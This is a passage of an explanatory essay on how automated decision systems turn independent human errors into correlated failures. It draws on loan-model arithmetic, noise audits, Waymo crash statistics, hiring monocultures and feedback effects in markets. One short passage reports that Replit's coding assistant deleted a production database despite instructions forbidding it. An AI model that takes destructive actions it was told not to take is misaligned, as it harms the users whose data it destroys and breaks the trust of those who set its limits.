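# Where unpredictability should live in human-AI systems, and who bears its risk

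## What it means for unpredictability to move

When an organisation gives one automated system the decisions that many people used to make separately, the number of mistakes may well fall. But mistakes that used to happen one person at a time can start to happen together, so a system with a better average can also have much worse bad days. The arithmetic behind this is decades old, and researchers on financial stability and on AI have returned to it because a great many decisions now depend on a small number of models.

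If a bank has 100 loan officers, and each handles one application with a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the bank should expect 10 errors per batch. The officers make mistakes for separate reasons, such as misreading a payslip or being tired, so their errors are independent. The number of errors varies from batch to batch. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the spread in errors. For independent decisions, the variance of the count is Np(1−p), where N is the number of decisions and p is the chance that each is wrong. Here the variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3 errors. About one batch in 500 has 20 or more errors.

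Now the bank replaces the officers with one model that errs on 5% of applications, so it should expect 5 errors per batch. In the extreme case, anything that makes the model fail, such as a corrupted data feed, makes it fail on the whole batch. Then 95 batches in 100 have no errors, and the other five are wrong on every application. The standard deviation is about 22. The bank has halved its expected errors, but it used to have a one-in-500 chance of twenty or more errors in a batch, and it now has a one-in-20 chance of a hundred.

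Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and the correlation ρ measures where they fall. It is 0 when an error on one application makes an error on another no more likely, and 1 when the two always go wrong together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on voting among AI systems, defines ρ for right-or-wrong decisions as (P − p²)/[p(1−p)], where P is the probability that two decisions are both wrong and p² is what that probability would be if the errors were independent. The variance of the count is then Np(1−p)[1+(N−1)ρ]. For the model with ρ = 0.2, the variance is 4.75 × 20.8, or 98.8, and the standard deviation is about 10.

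| Who decides | Correlation | Expected errors in 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, 10% error | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Officers, 10% error | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Model, 5% error | 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Model, 5% error | 0.2 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Model, 5% error | 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

A correlation (ρ) of only about 0.009 between the model's errors is enough to erase its advantage in steadiness over independent officers. But the example first assumed that officers err independently, which understates how much their results vary. Real officers share a manual, a training course and a local economy. At a correlation of 0.1, their error count varies as much from batch to batch as the model's does at 0.2, and they make twice as many errors. Any claim that automation has made failures more clustered therefore needs a figure for how clustered they were before.

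If every wrong decision costs the same and the costs add up, the bank should use the model however correlated its errors are, because only the average matters over many batches. The spread around that average matters when the hundredth error in a batch does more damage than the first, as it does for a bank that can absorb five bad loans but would fail with a hundred. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, a paper on banking after the crisis of 2007–2009, makes its argument under the same condition. The holdings that individual banks prefer conflict with those that best support the system if the regulator gives extra weight to avoiding several failures at once.

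### Why adding deciders stops helping

The usual remedy for noisy judgement is to average more of it. To see where that stops working, let N deciders each make an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between all the different members. There are N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ², so:

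Var(sum) = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²

Averaging divides the sum by N, and that divides its variance by N²:

Var(average) = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term divided by N shrinks towards zero as more deciders join. The term ρσ² doesn't depend on N, so it remains however many deciders are added, and it is called the correlation floor. When the correlation is positive, one can picture each error as a private piece plus a common piece. The private pieces cancel in an average because some are too high and others too low, but the common piece is the same for every decider, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

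*Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, uses this standard formula to explain a prediction method that averages hundreds of decision trees. Because ρ limits how much averaging can reduce variance, the method lowers ρ by letting each tree choose among only a random handful of variables at each split. In the chapter's spam-filtering test, the method misclassified 4.88% of messages, compared with 5.4% for averaged trees without that extra randomness. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same variance decomposition to language models trading in a simulated market and puts the floor at roughly half of a single model's variance.

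For right-or-wrong decisions, σ² is p(1−p), and the variance of the error rate cannot fall below p(1−p)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. In the loan example with ρ = 0.2, this floor corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points. If a bank put a million applications through the model instead of a hundred, with the same correlation among all of them, the standard deviation of its error rate would fall only from 9.9 points to 9.7. With independent officers, it would fall from 3 points to 0.03.

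A group of N deciders with correlation ρ is worth N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent deciders, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's work on survey samples in 1965 and Clemen and Winkler's on combining forecasts in 1986. A thousand members with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten (*Odds Law*, 2026), and the bank's hundred model decisions at 0.2 are worth about five.

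This limit may not carry over to committees. The loan officers each decide their own case, so the floor on the variance limits how steady the total can be. A committee votes on a single case, where a floor on the variance does not necessarily put a floor on the error rate. *Odds Law* proves that if shared influences only add noise, and never push the members' accuracy below one half, the majority vote still converges on the right answer as the committee grows. Errors persist when a shared influence can push the whole committee's accuracy below one half. How much error remains depends on the correlation between members. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates that an infinitely large majority vote would keep between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error, over the range of correlations it measured among language models.

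### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call a system unpredictable may mean different things. Sometimes they mean that individual decisions vary, so the same applicant would have received a different answer at another desk or on another day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over several steps, such as buying something or changing software. They run the same task repeatedly and compute (2s−1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because the score measures only how consistent the results are.

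Errors are correlated when they occur on the same cases or at the same moment, whether they come from several deciders or from one decider making many decisions. This correlation can't be detected from any single decision. An auditor who checks one file from each batch will find the model wrong 5% of the time, whether ρ is 0 or 1.

Tail risk is the chance of a rare outcome far worse than the average. Correlation can create it, but so can a single agent acting alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does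 catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

A correlation figure also doesn't determine how bad the tail is. *The Six Sigma Agent* models a correlation of ρ as a mixture in which all the deciders are right or wrong together with probability ρ, and are otherwise independent. On that model, the bank's system with ρ = 0.2 gets an entire batch wrong once in a hundred batches. If the error rate instead varies from batch to batch, usually near zero but occasionally high (a beta distribution with a mean of 5%), the correlation and the standard deviation stay the same, but an entire batch is wrong only about once in thirty million. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports that eleven agents with a 5% error rate could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the "six sigma" standard of 3.4 errors per million. Its own formula contradicts this, because even at a correlation of 0.2, the cases where all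 the agents are wrong together contribute one error in a hundred.

Surprise depends on who is watching and what they expected. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it is never surprised by the result. Someone who audits ten batches from the fully correlated loan model has a 60% chance of seeing no errors, and would then probably conclude that the model is excellent. This problem is acute for financial crises. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, puts their frequency at one in 43 years and points out that the data an AI system could learn from come from the middle of the distribution. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but without warning.

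These can move in opposite directions. In the loan example, switching to a fully correlated model reduces the spread in single decisions but raises both correlated error and tail risk. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models a more realistic case, in which investors must stay in a market or run from it, each relying on a noisy private estimate of how strong the financial system is. A crisis follows if enough of them run. AI makes the estimates more accurate. In the simplest version of the model, this doesn't change the level of strength at which a crisis begins. Above that level, the market is calmer because investors who used to run by mistake now stay. Below it, investors who used to stay by mistake now run with everyone else. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably lower day-to-day volatility while raising tail risk, a theoretical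 prediction that needs testing against actual markets.

### Inspectable systems and the machine layer

Some people would accept a more correlated system if it were inspectable, meaning that an outsider could find out what it decided, why, and what would have changed the decision.

In March 2022 the American credit bureau Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), until 8 April some models calculated date-based facts, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring formulas therefore used the wrong inputs, and more than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The order attributes this to an ordinary coding error. The case has the same structure as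 the bank's shared model.

Equifax could inspect the failure after the event. One code change explained it, and the company's own analysis of shifted scores produced the counts above. Nobody could trace the effects of a hundred loan officers' moods this way. As for borrowers, American law lets them dispute information in their credit files, but Equifax maintains that the error affected no information in the credit reports, according to Manins (2026), *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*. If so, a borrower who checked her report in April 2022 would have found nothing in it to dispute.

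Equifax also sold some of the wrong underlying facts to customers, and the CFPB found that scores other companies computed from them may have been wrong as well. When such a chain runs without a person deciding each step, it forms a machine layer, the part of a system in which automated systems respond to one another. In a credit chain, data mostly flows one way. Trading programs react to each other's reactions, and among them ρ can go from low on a quiet morning to close to 1 an hour later.

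Inspecting each program is not enough to understand the layer, and the programs themselves are often opaque. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes Bank of England staff warning that if several firms trade on opaque models, neither the firms nor their supervisors will easily predict the effect on markets. World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* also describes hidden channels between AI systems that people can neither observe nor understand in real time, but it gives little evidence for this claim.

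The total amount of unpredictability isn't fixed, so whether it has moved is an empirical question. If a model makes fewer errors and they stay nearly independent, unpredictability has shrunk without moving. It has moved if individual decisions became steadier while several decisions failing together became more likely or more severe.

Where unpredictability should be is a separate question about design and what people value. Flight software must respond the same way every time, and Rabanser and colleagues treat variance in such systems as a liability. But designers of random forests deliberately add randomness to each tree to make the forest's overall predictions more stable.

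Somebody also bears the loss when many decisions fail together. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders for interest-rate adjustments, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, but that does little for a borrower whom a lender had turned away. In August 2026, more than four years after the error, lawyers asked a judge to approve a $100 million settlement covering about 4 million people, or about $25 each if everyone claims. Equifax denies liability.

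## The case that machines make decisions steadier and easier to inspect

The case for automation starts from the fact that people disagree a lot when they judge the same thing, and seldom notice. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) is named for this kind of unwanted variation in judgment, as when two judges in one courthouse give different sentences for the same crime, or one doctor makes a different decision in the afternoon than in the morning.

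Their best-known evidence comes from noise audits, in which many people judge the same case separately. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist among the three authors, described the audit that first drew him to the subject. An insurance company wrote up routine, realistic cases of financial firms wanting cover against fraud. About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, each read a case and put a dollar value on it. The audit measured noise between any two underwriters as the difference between their premiums divided by the average of the two. This doesn't require knowing the correct premium, because if two people price the same risk differently, at least one of them is wrong.

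*How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% between an insurer's premium quotes for the same case. When the company's claims adjusters valued identical claims, the median difference was 43%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives two quotes, $9,500 and $16,700, that differ by almost exactly the median amount for premiums. If the quotes follow a bell curve, a median difference of 55% means a standard deviation of roughly half the average premium. When 828 senior executives from various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, their median answer was 10%, which would put two typical quotes at about $12,450 and $13,750.

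Quotes that are too high or too low both cost an insurer money, because it sells each policy at one underwriter's price, not at the average. If a risk is worth $13,000, a customer quoted $9,500 accepts and the insurer loses money, while a customer quoted $16,700 goes to a competitor. These losses don't cancel out, so the cost of noise grows with the number of policies.

The company doesn't notice because it has no reason to pay two underwriters to price the same policy. Experienced professionals mostly compare their judgements with their own earlier ones. Kahneman called this "the illusion of agreement", according to CLM, an association for insurance-claims professionals.

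These figures come from one company, but researchers have found similar disagreement elsewhere. In a sentencing study summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams, reviews a century of research on marking. In one study, 28 graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement and were inconsistent even when re-marking their own work.

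The shared manual in the earlier example could lead loan officers to err on the same cases. Judging by the grading result, a shared rubric doesn't always have that effect, because graders who made the same mistakes would have agreed with one another. So human noise, though undesirable, can come with independent errors.

A fixed formula has no noise in this sense, since the same file always gets the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, as Equifax's scores were, so the case for automation depends on accuracy as well as consistency. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of pre-trial release in New York, where an algorithm was better than judges at telling low-risk from high-risk defendants. In principle, courts could use it to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

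### Running the same decision again

Kleinberg and colleagues also make the main argument that algorithms are easier to inspect. They consider screening decisions, such as hiring and college admissions, and ask how a court could find out whether someone discriminated. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or she may not know whether she did it. For the second possibility, they cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In one experiment, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost all of them denied that position had influenced them when asked.

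Choosing between identical stockings is an unusual task because there is no good reason to prefer one over another. Someone who prices an insurance policy from a checklist may know her own reasons better, but a court can't tell from her testimony whether she does.

An investigator can examine an algorithm's decision without relying on testimony. She changes only one feature in the rejected applicant's file, such as the applicant's sex, and runs the program again. If the decision changes, that feature made the difference. She can't do this with a human manager, who remembers the first file and is no longer in the same state of mind as when he made the decision.

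The method works without anyone understanding the code. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading it, and that it has to be run. They also separate the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that produces the screener from past data. This lets investigators look beyond a single applicant's rejection. If a firm hires fewer women, they can check whether the trainer was set to predict a reasonable outcome (say, sales revenue), what data it used, and whether the screener uses sex directly. If none of these explains the gap, the cause is probably disadvantages that existed before anyone applied.

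Kleinberg and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast between machines and people when they call experiments on human decision-makers impossible. Researchers can send employers matched applications that differ only in the name, and a noise audit is also an experiment on human judgement. But such tests measure how a group of decision-makers behaves, and can't show why a particular manager rejected a particular applicant.

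Getting access to the algorithm is a bigger difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and open it to examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, describes the code behind decision-assistance tools as inscrutable, unintuitive and often secret. He is mainly concerned with whether users can foresee errors. A tool that advises doctors may look for patterns that people can't recognise, so a doctor often can't tell its errors from its successes when she has to act. Re-running the tool helps only afterwards, once somebody has a reason to question the decision.

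### Driverless cars as a test

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the most evidence on machines replacing human decision-makers in a dangerous task. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
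|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's rates also vary less between cities. The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest. Differences in how readily people report crashes may explain part of the variation in human rates.

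The human crash figures come from police reports, and Waymo raises them to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. They read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The results varied more by city than Waymo's own did. Waymo's rate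 of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to report it.

So the average is much better, but Waymo's cars share software, and several of them can make the same mistake. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

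It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had suspended freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed freeway work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company began restoring the rides in late July. The DMV based its November order on "recurring incursions" into work zones where people were present, despite the earlier corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

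Waymo also had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they couldn't cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The company issued another recall because its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads but fail to stop, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes.

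The DMV's statement covers only the three Waymos that entered the closure on Route 101. Measuring how strongly the cars' errors are correlated would also require the number that reached the closure and stayed out.

The 82% figure isn't conclusive. It excludes freeways, and because it counts only injury crashes, it misses dangerous driving that injures no one, such as a car driving among construction workers without hitting them. Waymo also calculates the margins of error on its crash rates with a Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent. If a single software fault can cause a cluster of crashes, those margins are too narrow. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

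Even so, many of the cars would have to fail together to reverse the result on injuries. They had 841 fewer injury crashes than Waymo would expect of human drivers. In a fleet of about 4,000, one car in five would have to injure someone in a single failure to cancel that difference. The total number of injuries on surface streets is therefore still a reason to prefer the machines. Failing together matters more for other harms, such as stalled cars blocking many junctions during a blackout while fire engines need to get through.

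Shared software also helps, because Waymo can correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. The November incidents show that a correction can also be inadequate across the fleet.

### Asking easy questions many times

Organisations now give many decisions to general-purpose language models, which, unlike a fixed formula, can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a noise audit of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout.

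Each model answered every question six times. From these runs, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. This measure is strict, because a single wrong answer in six cuts a question's score from 1 to one third.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but only 85.8% on the strict measure. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%.

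We should expect a fall like that when a test requires 16 correct answers in a row. If the top five models had made errors independently at their single-try rates, they would have scored only about 60%. They did better because their errors are concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.9% with four attempts at a question and 97.8% with one, so when it fails, it nearly always fails every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest comes from questions where its answers varied.

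Kelly and colleagues didn't test people with the same repetition, so the exam can't show that people are steadier. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right. The strict measure requires getting a whole family right, including the original, so people could score at most 90.8% on it, slightly below the best model's score but within its margin of error. If people's errors were independent, they would score about 21%. The choice of questions also favoured people, since the researchers dropped any original that fewer than three of four raters solved and kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in earlier testing.

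The results are a bigger problem for the argument about inspection. A model's failure on one question only weakly predicts failure on the near-copies. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any failure had just one. So an investigator who changes an applicant's sex and gets a different decision can't conclude from one changed result that sex made the difference, because a harmless rewording or a second run of the same file might also have changed it. She has to run both versions many times and compare how often each succeeds.

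People are also badly placed to guess where models will fail. The raters did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The raters found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, but the models struggled with both. Across 19 question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

Models from competing companies can also fail on the same question. In one set of four variants of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants had only 11 wrong answers in total. A majority vote among the models would have got the first variant wrong. The researchers had selected variants that earlier models failed, which may exaggerate the overlap.

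### What a re-run leaves out

An exam's questions stay the same however a model answers them, and a job application stays the same whatever a hiring program decides. This is why re-running the program with one input changed can explain a rejection. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to screening decisions like these and note that other kinds need their own analysis.

In a market, a trading program's decisions affect the data it receives next. Suppose a program sold shares one afternoon, and an investigator wants to know whether a false price report was the cause. She can rerun the program on the day's data with the report corrected, and she may find that it would have bought shares instead. But the prices recorded after the sale reflect how other firms' programs reacted to it, so they are not the prices the program would have faced if it had bought.

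This problem remains even if fast traders steady prices on ordinary days and every program passes an audit on its own. To extend the re-run, the investigator would need the other firms' programs, each program's state at that moment, and the order in which their messages arrived. The record-keeping Kleinberg and colleagues propose would give her the components of one firm's program.

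## The case that automation moves unpredictability into machine interactions

Separate arguments from accident research, economics, finance and control engineering support the conclusion that automation shifts unpredictability from individual decisions to interactions between machines. These arguments depend on different conditions. For example, a shared hiring algorithm can do harm without any program reacting to another, while a market can become unstable even if all its trading programs are different.

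### Complex systems and the people who watch them

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

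In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents like this because they combine two properties. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, which he called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning the links between their parts are so fast or rigid that a fault spreads before anyone can understand it and step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions.

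Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for many years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. They credited the safety record to expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to learn from them.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both sides. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He rated manufacturing much lower, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make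 the theory circular. The high reliability researchers' reply also misjudges coupling, because air traffic control isn't tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

Engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Perrow's argument applies to a machine layer only if its links are too fast or rigid for anyone to intervene. An investigator has to establish that from the system's design rather than infer it from the failure.

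His point about interactions is harder to dismiss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Leveson's approach to AI, notes that many accidents happen while every part of a system works as intended. Leveson and colleagues also accept his doubts about backups. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. Having two seals had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

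Slowing a system down only helps if the person who steps in knows what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether operators would. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators' job becomes watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they don't use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when she has to take over, even though the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

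Bainbridge also noticed that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, the controller pumps in more water and the level stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. The operator learns about the leak when there is little margin left to correct it.

Bainbridge's argument depends on people remaining the backup, so it is weaker for a driverless car that can pull over by itself. Practice on simulators helps, but she pointed out that it can't cover faults nobody has thought of. Her argument also affects how to read error statistics. People in a heavily automated system may make many mistakes because they get only the cases that the machine couldn't handle.

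### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that firms can lose by sharing an algorithm even without an unexpected shock. In their model, two firms hire one person each. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

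Suppose there are three candidates. Ann is worth $100,000 to whichever firm hires her, Bea $50,000 and Cal nothing. A recruiter's most likely ranking is the correct one, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, so the recruiter puts Ann first 57.1% of the time. For the algorithm, each wrong pair divides the probability by 2.2, so it puts Ann first 60.2% of the time. This is the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking error that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

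| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | $62,070 | $61,350 |
| The algorithm | $64,080 | $61,940 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then expects a hire worth $61,940, about $130 less than if both had kept their recruiters.

When both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so nobody hires Ann if it ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. A single recruiter makes that mistake more often, 14.3% of the time, but a second recruiter judges Ann separately, so both miss her only 11.6% of the time.

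The loss in this example is tiny, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts Ann first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with a recruiter, and above it, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own three-candidate example, where errors follow a bell curve, the loss can be about 4%.

They prove that, for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its runner-up. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other kinds of error don't. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In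 another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that monoculture does less harm than its critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that recruiters' errors aren't independent either, since recruiters tend, for instance, to overrate attractive candidates. A shared algorithm could also combine the estimates that firms would otherwise make separately. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this pooled algorithm chose the best people, separate estimates came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. It is unclear whether rival firms would pool their information in practice.

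Hedden and Raghavan also cite a proof that if firms can choose their ranking methods freely, the total value of their hires will be at least half the best possible total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

They take more seriously the objection that if everyone relies on a single platform and it ranks a good candidate low, recruiters may never look at her, and the platform gets no evidence that it was wrong. Such a shared mistake could last for years without a visible failure. In their simulations, groups that kept their information separate were collectively better at finding the better of two options.

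### The same people rejected everywhere

A small average loss can still fall heavily on a few people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used only 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. Even different models used much the same information about an applicant, because pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days.

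On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If they had decided independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with the one in 6,000 or so expected from independent decisions at the average rate. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people.

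Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment to see whether this pattern was specific to a shared vendor. Researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so none had much reason to be rejected everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, and even good recruiters working separately would repeatedly reject the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how much of the excess comes from shared mistakes.

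They also ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so no one was excluded from the whole market. But applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Sharing one may change which people are left out, and it may be no worse for any particular group. This is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms create unemployment, but it doesn't help an applicant who treats each application as a fresh chance when the shared algorithm makes a second rejection more likely after the first.

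Firms can share a component without producing this effect. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), measures the effect as the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. This ratio is about 3 for people who applied to four pymetrics positions, calculated using the average rejection rate. In the paper's tests, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them from the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent failures, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different language models tend to make errors together.

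### Reactions that feed on themselves

Unlike hiring algorithms, which can fail together without interacting, trading programs respond to one another, and their responses can create new risk. Jon Danielsson and the economist Hyun Song Shin called this endogenous risk, as opposed to risk from outside the system. They compared it to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge on its opening day in June 2000, when pedestrians adjusted their steps to the bridge's movement, which made it sway more.

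Machines reacting to one another can calm a market or destabilise it, depending on which way they react and how strongly. Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 1%, and each 1% fall triggers automated sales that lower it by another 0.5%. The total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2%. If each 1% fall leads to a further 0.9%, the total is 10%. If it leads to a further 1% or more, the price keeps falling until something else stops it. But if the machines buy when the price drops, so that each 1% fall leads to a 0.5% recovery, the price ends up only about 0.67% lower.

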